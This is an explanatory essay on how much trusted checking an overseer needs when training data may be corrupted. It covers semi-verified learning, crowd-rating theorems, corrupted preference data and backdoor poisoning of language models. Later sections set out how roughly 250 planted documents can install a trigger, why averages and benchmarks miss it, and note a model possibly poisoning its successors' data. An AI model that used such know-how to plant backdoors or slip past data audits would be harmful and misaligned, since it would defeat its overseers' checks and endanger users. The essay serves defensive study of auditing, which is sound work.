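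The factor 1/ε⁴ is unavoidable when the untrusted data leave that many possibilities open. In Chen and colleagues' worst case, the untrusted data look the same whichever of the L shifts is the true one, so only the verified points can identify it. Each verified point carries at most about 2ε² units of information about the shift, and identifying one of L possibilities takes about log L units. So k must be at least about log L/(2ε²), which matches the upper bound apart from constants. The worst case needs only a number of dimensions proportional to the break-even figure, not an astronomical one, because the shifts can point in well-separated directions instead of exactly perpendicular ones.

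The constants are large. Suppose the best entry on the list is within η of μ. It reliably beats rivals at least 4η away from it, but a closer rival may win, so the chosen entry can be up to 5η from μ. The overseer therefore needs a list with η = ε/5, which multiplies the number of verified points by about 1,250, from 53,000 to 66 million even if C is 1. The information argument gives a lower limit of only about 1,500 in this case. The true numbers could be much higher or lower than those in the table, so the table is best used to see how they grow.

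### The price in untrusted data and computing time

The list-size theorem assumes unlimited untrusted data and doesn't say how to compute the list quickly. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that works with a finite dataset. It first looks for a small set of directions that contains nearly all the possible means, by filtering out examples that distort averages of high-degree polynomials. It then tries every point on a fine grid within those directions and keeps a point if some tenth of the examples look Gaussian around it. The number of untrusted examples this needs is

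n = d^(O(log L)) + exp(L)

and the running time can grow even faster, with a term that is doubly exponential in log L.

For fixed α and ε, this is polynomial in d, and Chen and colleagues present the algorithm as efficient in that sense. But even at ε = 1, with 100 qualities and constants again set to 1, the first term is about 40 billion and the second about 10⁸⁷. At ε = 0.1, the second term is the exponential of 10²³⁰. The proof also uses polynomials of degree 100·log²(1/α)/ε², which is 530 at ε = 1 and 53,000 at ε = 0.1. Its bound on the number of directions to search is so large that it doesn't narrow the search for any real dataset.

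A better algorithm could avoid very little of this at ε = 0.1, because the million examples don't contain enough information to locate the true mean. Suppose the true mean lies 0.4 from some point c. An attacker who knows this can place the 900,000 bad examples so that the whole million looks like an ordinary Gaussian sample centred on c. This fails only where the honest tenth alone is denser than that Gaussian, about 6 standard deviations or more from c in the direction of the shift. Only about one honest example in 70 million falls there, so the overseer's 100,000 honest examples are unlikely to include any.

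The untrusted data therefore can't reveal the direction of a shift of r = 0.4, and the verified points have to find it alone. With many qualities, combining the verified average with the knowledge that μ is about r from c takes

k = d · (1/ε² − 1/r²)

verified points. At ε = 0.1, this is about 94 per quality instead of 100. So against this attacker a million untrusted examples save the overseer at most about 6% of the checking, however clever the algorithm or fast the computer. Even halving the number would require about 10⁵⁹ untrusted examples. The break-even dimension of 530 assumes unlimited untrusted data, and an overseer with a million examples will in practice never reach a worthwhile saving at this tolerance.

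At ε = 1, by contrast, the shifts are too large for an attacker to hide, since many honest examples would reveal them. This argument therefore doesn't rule out a million examples being useful there, so the obstacle may be purely computational. Nobody has shown whether a practical algorithm exists.

Robust statistics has other problems where the data contain the answer but fast algorithms apparently can't extract it. One example, described in the University of Washington lecture notes *Some open problems in robust statistics (and friends)* (2025), is estimating a d-dimensional mean with only s non-zero coordinates. About s·log d examples are enough when the data are clean, but efficient methods seem to need about s²·log d when some are corrupted. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) proves that, under a different model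 of corruption, any statistical query algorithm for estimating a Gaussian mean needs either substantially more examples than the information limit or exponential time. Neither result covers the semi-verified problem, but they make it less surprising that the gap at ε = 1 has not yet been closed.

### When the honest data are not Gaussian

Chen and colleagues' count is independent of the dimension only because they assume Gaussian data. Zhao and Wan studied the semi-verified problem under the weaker assumption of bounded variance, and they solve it without first producing a list. Their algorithm filters the untrusted points until few directions with excess variance remain. It then uses the average of the verified points in about 8/α directions and the average of the remaining untrusted points in all the others.

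This method needs only one verified point to reach an error of order σ/√α, whereas choosing from a list takes about log(1/α) points. With more than one verified point, the overseer also doesn't need to know α precisely. But the proved constants are again large. At α = 0.1 and σ = 1, the bound on the expected squared error with k verified points is about 240/k + 2,400, which means an error of about 51 for a single point. Using that point alone as the estimate would give a smaller error than this bound in fewer than about 2,600 dimensions. With 100 qualities, the method would still rely on the verified points in 80 of the 100 directions.

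Zhao and Wan also proved that, under this assumption, the number of verified points needed for a smaller error grows with the logarithm of the dimension. If k is at most

log(d/4) / (2α(log(2/α) + 1))

then the error of any method is at least σ/√(2α) with a probability of about one half. At α = 0.1, this means that four verified points can't guarantee an error below 2.2σ with 100 qualities, and 15 can't with a million. These are small numbers, but they are only lower limits, and no published method comes close to them for a tolerance like 0.1.

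Some experiments suggest that the approach works better than its constants imply. Zhao and Wan tested it on distributed learning, in which many machines each compute how a model's weights should change and a central machine combines their answers. They used 500 machines, 350 of them corrupted, and 50 verified examples. In a simulated regression problem with 100 or more weights, the new method worked, while two earlier methods that also use verified data failed to reach a reasonable answer. The new method also did best at training a small neural network to recognize handwritten digits, although the theory offers no useful guarantee for that network because it has about 25,000 weights, far more than there were machines. However, the corrupted machines in the regression test sent only random noise, which is much easier to handle than a planted clump of answers designed to look honest.

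### Whether the best possible rate is known

Chen and colleagues credit the open question behind their corollary to *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, by Chaudhuri and colleagues. Jerry Li is an author of both papers. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* covers a more general situation in which each example has its own known probability of being corrupt. The semi-verified model is the special case where this probability is zero for a few examples and close to one for the rest.

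For Gaussian data, Chaudhuri and colleagues' best method discards every example whose corruption probability is above some threshold and uses the rest. In the semi-verified case, this means discarding all the untrusted data, so the squared error is d/k. Their lower bound is smaller by a factor of √d, and they call closing this gap perhaps the most pressing problem for future work. They also note that their upper bound can't be the best possible for semi-verified learning, because earlier methods achieve errors that don't grow with the dimension.

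With k = 10,000 verified points, d = 5,000 qualities, α = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, the method that discards the untrusted data has an error of 0.71, and the lower bound is 0.08. Chen and colleagues' formula, solved for the error, gives √(log(1/α)/√k), or 0.15. For Gaussian data with unlimited untrusted examples, their corollary and the information argument above together show that the smallest achievable squared error is of order d/k or log(1/α)/√k, whichever is smaller.

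The general question still appears to be open, both for arbitrary mixtures of corruption rates and for realistic amounts of untrusted data. The closest later result is *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026), which finds the best possible rate for Gaussian data when fewer than half of the examples are corrupt. The data lose their value as the corrupt share approaches one half. If 450 of 1,000 examples are corrupt, the effective sample size is only 100. The theorem doesn't cover the running case, where 90% of the data may be bad.

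AI doesn't seem to have settled the question either. OpenAI released hundreds of machine-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and *OpenAI Math* (2026) lists 40 groups of theoretical computer science results from that release. Judging by their titles, none is about list-decodable or semi-verified learning.

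## How many items to check when the data are people's ratings

In the results so far, the data are points in space, and the overseer wants to find the centre of the honest ones. With human feedback, the data are usually ratings from many people, each of whom rates some of the items. Most of these people may be careless or hostile, and the overseer wants to know which items are good. The overseer can rate a few items personally and use those ratings as the verified set.

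Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that a few personal ratings are enough, however many items there are. In their model, every item has a quality between 0 and 1. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, which means that their ratings match the overseer's on average and their errors are independent. The other raters can do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. The overseer wants to select the best items, which make up a share β of the total, and accepts a selection whose average quality is up to ε below the best possible. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this takes

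ratings by the overseer: 1/(βε²)

ratings by each rater: 1/(βα³ε⁴)

Suppose the overseer of the million examples hires people to rate them, a fifth of the raters are reliable (α = 0.2), and half of the examples are good (β = 0.5). With ε = 0.1, the overseer has to rate about 200 examples, which takes about 17 hours at five minutes each. Each rater has to rate about 2.5 million examples.

### Why 200 checks can be enough

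Without the crowd, the overseer would have to check most of the million items, because knowing the quality of one doesn't help with the next. With the crowd's ratings, the overseer only has to find out which of a few groups of raters prefers items that are actually good. Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, so they form one large group, and there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size, which is five here.

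If the overseer rates k₀ random items, about βk₀ of them belong to any one selection. The average of those ratings is within about 1/√(βk₀) of the selection's quality, and setting this error equal to ε gives the formula k₀ = 1/(βε²). In the example, about 100 of the 200 checks fall in each selection, and the average of 100 ratings between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most 0.05. The full theorem multiplies the formula by log(1/(αβε)), which raises the 200 checks to about 900, and by an unstated constant. When α is at most β, every method needs at least about 1/(βε²) ratings, because the task is then as hard as detecting a slight bias in a coin.

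The overseer can't skip this step, because a dishonest majority can copy the reliable raters' ratings and shuffle which items they belong to, just as an attacker can copy and shift honest data points. The overseer should also rate last, so that the adversaries can't see the overseer's ratings before giving their own.

### How the method finds the groups

The ratings form a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. Nearly all of the table is empty, and two raters almost never rate the same item, so comparing rows directly doesn't work. Instead, the algorithm fills in a second table that marks each rater's likely favourites and makes it agree with the known ratings as well as possible.

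Two limits keep this table from fitting the noise. Each row can mark only a share β of the items. Otherwise, a spammer who gave top marks to a random half of the items would outweigh an honest rater who praised only a tenth. The whole table must also have a small *nuclear norm* (the sum of its singular values), which roughly means that its rows follow a few shared patterns. The algorithm can then fill the gaps in a reliable rater's row using the ratings of others with similar tastes.

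Adversaries can exploit this sharing because only the limit on the nuclear norm connects one rater's row to another's. The hardest part of the proof is showing that doing so gives them little influence over the reliable rows. Finally, the algorithm scores each row using the overseer's ratings of the items that row marks, averages the αn highest-scoring of the n rows, and rounds the result to a definite selection.

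### Why each rater has so much to do

At ten seconds per rating, 2.5 million ratings would take one person about three and a half years of full-time work. The theorem also assumes at least as many items as raters, and the number of ratings each person must give grows in proportion to the ratio of items to raters. Since nobody can rate more items than exist, the theorem only applies to crowds of at least 2.5 million people. It doesn't cover the running case, which has only a million examples.

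The number of ratings that must be checked is probably much lower. Steinhardt and colleagues allow the nuclear norm to be 2/ε times larger than usual, to limit what the adversaries can do, and they don't know whether this is necessary. The number of ratings their proof requires grows with the square of that factor. If the factor is unnecessary, the formula would contain ε² instead of ε⁴, and the requirement would fall to about 25,000 ratings. They suggest, by loose analogy with results on finding communities in networks, that the lowest possible requirement might be log(1/α)/(min(α, β)·ε²) when there are as many raters as items. That would be about 800 ratings, or 67 hours of work at five minutes each.

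When raters are less accurate, both the overseer and the raters must provide more ratings. Suppose items are either good or bad, and a reliable rater is right only 60% of the time. The theorem still applies, but its error bound triples. Returning the bound to its original level takes nine times as many ratings by the overseer, or 1,800, and 81 times as many by each rater, or 200 million.

### What a few ratings per person can reveal

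Most people will only answer a few questions. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, therefore asked how small the reliable share can be when each rater judges only r items, chosen at random. Each item is either good or bad, and a reliable rater gets each one wrong with probability p, independently of the others. They proved that an overseer who checks a few random items can recover nearly all the true values if

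α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r

and that the ratings can be worthless if α equals this threshold. With ten items per rater and no honest errors, the threshold is 1/1024, so recovery is possible even if more than 99.8% of the crowd is hostile.

Recovery fails at the threshold because the adversaries can make every combination of answers equally common, so the ratings look the same whatever the truth is. For example, with two items per rater and no honest errors, the threshold is one quarter. Each item is either good or bad, so there are four possible pairs of answers. The reliable quarter of the raters all give the correct pair, and if the adversaries divide themselves equally among the other three, each pair comes from a quarter of the crowd. In general, a reliable rater gets all r items right with probability (1 − p)^r, so reliable raters contribute a share α(1 − p)^r to the correct combination. At the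 threshold this share is exactly 1/2^r, and the adversaries can bring every other combination up to the same share.

Above the threshold, the correct combination always has a share greater than 1/2^r. The shares of all 2^r combinations add up to 1, so at least one combination has a share of 1/2^r or less, and the overseer can rule it out. Every set of r items therefore gives a constraint that these items don't have this combination of values. Finding values that satisfy many such constraints is a *constraint satisfaction problem*, a standard problem in computer science.

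The constraints may have more than one solution, which is why the overseer still has to check some items. With two items per rater, Meister and Valiant's algorithm works as follows:

- For any item x and any other item y, one of the two values of x determines y. If the ruled-out combination is "x good, y bad", for example, then a good x means a good y.
- One of the two values of x must therefore determine at least half of the other items. The algorithm calls this the optimistic value of x, and the opposite one the pessimistic value.
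- The algorithm guesses that every item has its pessimistic value, and the overseer checks a random sample.
- If all the checks agree with the guess, the guess is right for nearly all items. If one check disagrees, that item has its optimistic value, which settles at least half of the others. The algorithm then repeats the process on the rest.

For larger r, the algorithm turns constraints on sets of r items into guesses about sets of r − 1 items, and so on down to single items. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of items, but the number of checks grows like (1/ε)·2^(2r)·log(1/δ), where ε is now the share of items the overseer may get wrong.

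A slower method needs far fewer checks. Any set of values that satisfies all the constraints is close to some entry on a list whose length is of order (1/ε)^r, apart from smaller factors. The overseer can use the checks to pick the best entry, as with the lists of means. This takes about (1/ε)·(r·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) checks, but the running time is at least n^r for n items. The table compares the two methods for ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, with all constants set to 1.

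| Items per rater | Smallest reliable share, no honest errors | Smallest reliable share, 20% honest errors | Checks, slow method | Checks, fast method | Raters for 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 39% | 76 | 480 | 1 million |
| 3 | 12.5% | 24% | 99 | 1,900 | 1 billion |
| 5 | 3.1% | 9.5% | 145 | 31,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 260 | 31 million | 10³⁰ |

Neither method is usable for a million examples. With ten items per rater, the slow method needs 260 checks, or about 22 hours of work, but it would need at least 10⁶⁰ steps of computation for a million examples. The fast method needs 31 million checks, more than the number of examples.

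The number of raters, shown in the last column, is a bigger obstacle. Enough people have to judge each possible set of r items, so there must be more than n^r raters. Even for 1,000 items and three ratings per person, that means more than a billion people. Meister and Valiant leave open whether a few ratings per person could be enough if the number of raters grows only in proportion to the number of items, as it does in the theorem of Steinhardt and colleagues. The guarantee also allows a tenth of the answers to be wrong, which is 100,000 in the running case. Getting every item right can require checking nearly all of them.

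The "data prism" in the title refers to a use with no adversary. A company might want to know what students think of its products but not know which of its customers' ratings came from students. It could hire a few students to rate some random products and treat all the other ratings as untrusted.

### Testing the raters

Most raters can be wrong without being malicious. In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2023) cite a finding that more than 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. They studied how to train a classifier when most of the crowd may be wrong or hostile but a trusted expert can answer a few questions. Their method sends the same example to many workers and records who gave each answer, so that each answer from the expert can eliminate bad workers.

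Suppose a fifth of the workers are reliable and never make mistakes. If more than 80% of the crowd agrees on a label, some reliable workers must be among them, so the label is correct. The algorithm requires 95% because it polls only a sample of the crowd. If agreement is lower, the expert supplies the right answer and the algorithm removes everyone who got it wrong. Adversaries who want to avoid removal therefore have to answer correctly, which does no harm.

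Each such check removes at least a fraction α/8 of the crowd, all of it unreliable. The reliable share rises from α to at least α/(1 − α/8), so 1/α falls by at least 1/8. Once α reaches 0.7, the algorithm uses a simple majority vote. Reaching 0.7 takes at most 29 checks from α = 0.2 and at most 69 from α = 0.1, which is less than six hours of work. This method requires far less work from the overseer than any other in this section. The crowd does about 1/α³ times as much work as a perfectly reliable crowd would, or 125 times as much at α = 0.2, ignoring constants and logarithms.

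The reliable workers' error rate must be below α/16, which is 1.25% at α = 0.2, because every check also removes the reliable workers who got that example wrong. Such a low error rate is unrealistic for subjective judgments.

### Corrupted preference data

Developers often train language models on people's preferences. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves.

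*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports that noise in real preference datasets often exceeds 20%. That is far too much for Zeng and Shen's method, though Meister and Valiant's threshold is still only 15% for four judgments per rater. Random errors do limited damage. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), halving the gap between a reward model's scores for good and bad responses required randomly swapping between a sixth and a third of the labels. Far fewer errors are needed when they are deliberate. *SAFER* (2025) cites attacks that succeeded by changing only 0.3% to 0.5% of the preference data.

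Recent experiments have mostly tested a hostile majority and a small verified set separately. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on judgments from simulated raters, some of whom always favoured the worse option. Their method learns a trust value for each rater. The value can be negative, which lets the method reverse a consistent adversary's judgments instead of discarding them. It learned the correct reward in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one adversary. With one reliable rater and three adversaries, it learned the reverse of the correct reward in all 200 runs and distrusted the reliable rater.

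Ratings also have the symmetry problem. Reversing the reward and every trust value leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the ratings alone can't determine which version is right, but a few verified comparisons could. If the correct version agrees with each verified comparison 80% of the time and the reversed version 20%, a majority vote over seven of them picks the wrong version only about 3% of the time. Similarly, the method in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) splits annotators into two groups, then needs either one trusted annotator or an honest majority to identify the honest group.

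Other methods without verified data also depend on most of the data being good. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) assumes that an attacker has reversed at most K of N comparisons, and removes the K whose reversal could do the most damage. The attacker's remaining influence is then at most K/(N − K) times the largest effect that reversing any one remaining comparison could have. This factor is about 0.01 if 1% of the comparisons are reversed, but 9 if 90% are, which makes the guarantee useless. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability using the language model's own judgments, and warns that this might fail if the model is badly misaligned to begin with.

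The best evidence that a small verified set helps comes from *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They estimated how much each training comparison increased a reward model's error on a verified set, and flagged the most harmful ones. In a training set of 15,000 comparisons, they reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer responses, or 4.2% to favour flattering ones. The method detected the reversed labels with an AUROC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for other detectors that score each comparison. About 50 verified comparisons were enough. But the AUROC fell to 0.62 when the verified set came from a different dataset, so a representative verified set mattered more than a large one.

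The method also worked on real errors. Among the 100 comparisons it ranked as most harmful in the original data, human checkers found 47 wrong labels, compared with 13 in a random 100. Min and colleagues also simulated a non-expert who labelled all 8,218 training pairs using the wrong priorities. Comparing these labels with an expert's small verified set increased the non-expert's agreement with the expert by 15.8%, and again about 50 verified pairs were enough. This test is closer to the theorems because the whole training set was unreliable, but the non-expert only weighed four qualities wrongly and didn't try to hide it.

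Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, tested a practical version of making a list and then choosing from it. They trained one network with 100 output heads, each a slightly different reward model, then gave more weight to the heads that agreed with a few labelled comparisons. One to five comparisons were enough to improve accuracy by 20% across 32 personalization tasks. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) similarly adapted a reward model to a new user with a few dozen comparisons. These results support the idea of a data prism, because they show that a few labels can identify one group's preferences in mixed data.

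Lee and colleagues also show that reweighting the heads can help only a little when the list doesn't contain a good answer. Reweighting with comparisons about harmlessness raised accuracy on harmlessness only from 51% to 58%, while a model trained directly on such data reached 73%. Their method doesn't guarantee that any head is close to the target, and nobody was trying to corrupt the training data.

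For many preferences, it is also unclear what the overseer would be verifying. In one dataset that *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined, two screened experts who compared the same pair of responses disagreed 50.1% of the time. An overseer who wants to recover what reliable raters think must first decide which raters are reliable, and that decision can change the verdict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

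## When the harm comes from a few hundred examples among millions

So far, we have assumed that most of the data could be bad. Now suppose an attacker has planted 250 examples among the million to install a backdoor, and the other 99.975% are honest. Because so few are planted, the overseer can accurately estimate averages over the honest examples without any verified examples. But those averages don't reveal the backdoor, and finding the planted examples by random checks takes a lot of work.

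### Does an attack need a share of the data or a number of examples?

Whether random audits can work on large datasets depends on whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data or only a fixed number of documents. Earlier research on poisoning pretraining data assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1%. At that share, a random sample of 3,000 documents has a 95% chance of containing at least one poisoned document, however large the dataset is. If the attacker needs only a fixed number, every honest document added to the dataset makes the poisoned ones harder to find without making the attack any harder.

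For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, so the researchers gave each model about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each dataset at random positions and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

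The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger, which is harmless but easy to measure. Perplexity is high when text is unpredictable, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the output had clearly broken down. The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share more than 20 times smaller.

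A second experiment used a different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen.

The fine-tuning results are closer to the running case. For GPT-3.5-turbo and the language-switching backdoor, between 50 and 90 planted examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues fitted curves to their fine-tuning results, which suggest that the number of planted examples needed for the attack grows roughly like log log n, where n is the dataset size. Going from a thousand examples to a million would add only about five planted examples for one model and seven for the other. A million is beyond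 the range they tested, and they warn that small changes in the data can change the fitted formula. Still, an overseer with a million fine-tuning examples should probably worry about 50 planted ones as well as 250.

It isn't clear why the number stays so steady. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, and that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Clean examples also almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo what the model learns from the planted ones.

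In one fine-tuning test, training on enough clean data after the planted examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. In another, 100 examples that directly contradicted the backdoor reduced it to below 30%. But an overseer can only write such examples after finding out what the backdoor does.

### How far the count of 250 generalizes

Later work mostly supports counting planted examples, but the number needed varies a lot. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found that the number of planted examples, not their share of the training data, also predicts whether a tool-using agent learns a backdoor.

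In small fine-tuning runs, a backdoor can require few planted examples, and adding a few more can sharply raise its success rate. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used datasets of roughly 550 examples and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With 15 planted examples the backdoor was just detectable, with 19 it worked about half the time, and with 23 it worked more than 90% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model needed 15 or fewer.

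More complex behaviours seem to need more poisoned documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent take a harmful action even after all its later training on clean data. In a single training run with 2,500 planted documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even though the model had 32 attempts at each. With more planted documents the effect was much stronger, and it grew with the size of the model. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share of the corpus.

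Other results don't show a steady trend with size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over another that needed no trigger. After ordinary fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several kinds of backdoor on models of up to 70 billion parameters and found no particular pattern. One kind took hold in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed completely at 7 and 70 billion.

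So 250 examples is a reasonable planning figure for a simple backdoor, but it isn't a safe lower limit. Anthropic says in its summary of the work by Souly and colleagues that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

### Why guarantees about averages miss a backdoor

Robust estimation works very well on this dataset. Suppose that the honest data have variance 1 in every direction and that the 250 planted examples, a share of 0.00025, all lie at a distance D from the honest average. As before, a variance test detects them once the variance they add, about 0.00025 × D², matches that of the honest data, which happens at

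D = 1/√0.00025 ≈ 63

At that distance, the planted examples shift the average by 0.00025 × 63, or about 0.016 standard deviations. Apart from constants and sampling error, an attacker cannot shift it further. With 100 qualities, an overseer who used only verified examples would need 100/0.016², or about 400,000 of them, to keep the error that small.

None of this protects against a backdoor, because the harm occurs only on inputs that the honest source almost never produces. Take two models that behave identically except when the trigger is present, and score each response between 0 and 1. If a fraction q of honest inputs contain the trigger, then

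|average score of model A − average score of model B| ≤ q

If the trigger appears in one honest input in a billion, the two models' averages over honest data differ by at most a billionth, even if model B does something terrible every time it sees the trigger. Therefore, even a tight guarantee about the average can't rule out a backdoor. Adding verified examples doesn't help, because they come from the same honest source, and a set of 10,000 would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing the trigger.

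The overseer could catch the trigger by adding a quality that records whether an example contains it, but this requires knowing what to look for. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases, and many harmless phrases will also appear in 250 examples out of a million.

Ordinary performance tests also report averages, and in practice they miss backdoors. Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored model with the original on eight standard benchmarks, and the scores differed by at most one percentage point. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

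A theoretical explanation for this comes from *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026), which exactly solves a very simple case where a single artificial neuron learns to separate two bell-shaped classes. If the attacker poisons a fraction π of one class, accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to π², because the first-order effects on the two classes cancel. At π = 0.00025, π² is about 6 in 100 million.

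Their model also implies that an audit that assumes a linear classifier will overestimate how conspicuous a rare trigger has to be. If the classifier is linear, an attacker who plants 100 times fewer examples needs a trigger 10 times as strong, which should make it easier to spot. If the neuron can learn a new feature from the data, as modern networks do, the trigger needs to be only about 3 times as strong. The required strength still rises as the share of planted examples falls, so the theory doesn't fully explain why the number of examples an attacker needs would stay constant as the dataset grows.

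The share of poisoned data does matter for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different proportions of corrupted text and measured their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity rose roughly as a power of the poisoned share, so diluting the bad data reduces this kind of harm. They deliberately didn't measure backdoors. Good average performance on a huge dataset gives an overseer evidence that general corruption is low, but almost none about whether the data contains a planted trigger.

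### How many random checks it takes to find one planted example

Suppose m of the N examples are poisoned. A random check misses them all with probability 1 − m/N, so k independent checks all miss with probability

(1 − m/N)^k ≈ exp(−km/N)

For a 95% chance of meeting at least one, this has to equal 0.05. The natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is about 3, which gives

k ≈ 3N/m

In the running case, with 250 planted examples in a million, the overseer needs 12,000 checks. At five minutes each, they take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's work. The overseer has to check a fraction 3/m of the data, where m is the number of planted examples. For 250 planted examples, that is 1.2% whatever the size of the dataset, so the number of checks grows in proportion to the dataset.

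| Examples in the dataset | Planted examples | Share to check | Checks | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 50 | 6% | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| 9 million | 250 | 1.2% | 108,000 | 9,000 |
| 100 million | 250 | 1.2% | 1.2 million | 100,000 |
| 100 million | 100,000 (0.1%) | 0.003% | 3,000 | 250 |

A hundred million documents is a realistic size for pretraining data. The planted documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. At that length, the 260 billion tokens used to train their largest model would be about 155 million documents. The last row of the table shows how little work the audit would take if attackers really needed 0.1% of the data.

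At $24 an hour, the 12,000 checks in the running case would cost $24,000, which most companies that train models could afford. But the formula assumes that the checker recognizes every planted example. If the checker recognizes only one in four, the overseer needs four times as many checks. Even one in four may be optimistic, because researchers did poorly at predicting the side effects of the datasets that Ye and colleagues produced. Checkers will also suspect some honest examples. If they suspect 1% of them, they will flag about 120 in a sample of 12,000, which contains about three planted examples on average.

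If the audit finds nothing, the overseer can be fairly confident that there are fewer than 250 planted examples, but not that there are none. An attacker who knows the size of the audit can plant fewer. The overseer should therefore set m to the smallest number of planted examples that might work, which for fine-tuning could be 50 or fewer.

Finding one planted example also doesn't remove the others. Since 100 documents failed in the pretraining experiments and 250 succeeded, an overseer might hope to disarm an attack by removing 150 of the 250. To do that with random checks alone, the overseer would have to read 60% of the dataset, which is 600,000 examples and 50,000 hours in the running case. Removing them is much faster if the first one found has a recognizable feature, such as the trigger, because a computer can then search for the rest.

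### What developers say they check

Anthropic has published some information about its checks, but not enough to use this formula. In its April 2026 risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers whether the model could poison the training data of its successors. The company runs "a limited set of automatic filters" over much, but not all, of its training data, and staff regularly spot-check the data by hand. The report doesn't state what share of the data the filters cover or how many examples people read, and Anthropic withholds some details to protect intellectual property.

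Anthropic expects these reviews to catch most attempts to add egregiously harmful fine-tuning data or large amounts of suspicious data. But it rates them as only a weak protection, doesn't think they are enough to rule out poisoning, and says they are unlikely to help when someone tampers with a small fraction of a dataset after filtering. In an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by NDTV (2026), the company said it expected backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

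Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists deduplication and classification among the company's data cleaning methods. Such standard cleaning isn't designed to find planted text. Graf and colleagues simulated planting text in the comment sections of web pages, then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps of an open pretraining dataset. They estimated that about 0.13% of crawled pages could carry planted text into the final corpus. Replacing ordinary comments with planted ones had no significant effect on whether a page got through.

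### Reading everything and checking only what looks suspicious

Random checks alone take too much work on large datasets, so a program has to scan every example and people have to focus on the ones it flags. The overseer can then use the verified examples to build this detector and decide what it should flag, instead of relying on a planted example turning up among them.

Anthropic took a similar approach when it searched for misuse in conversations between contractors and its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (August 2026) described a failure in the safeguards on those conversations. According to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 scanned the conversations Anthropic had kept, and people audited 62 that it had flagged as high-risk. They found no misuse that gave attackers practical help. A random audit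 for 250 bad conversations among 133 million would have taken about 1.6 million checks. But the auditors couldn't tell from 62 flagged conversations how many bad ones the scan had missed.

How much time a detector saves depends mainly on its false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the planted examples in the running case and 1% of the honest ones. That is 225 planted examples and about 10,000 honest ones, so about one flagged example in 45 is planted. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one planted example, the overseer needs to check about 136 flagged examples at random, which takes 11 hours instead of 1,000. Reading every flagged example would take about 850 hours and would find all 225.

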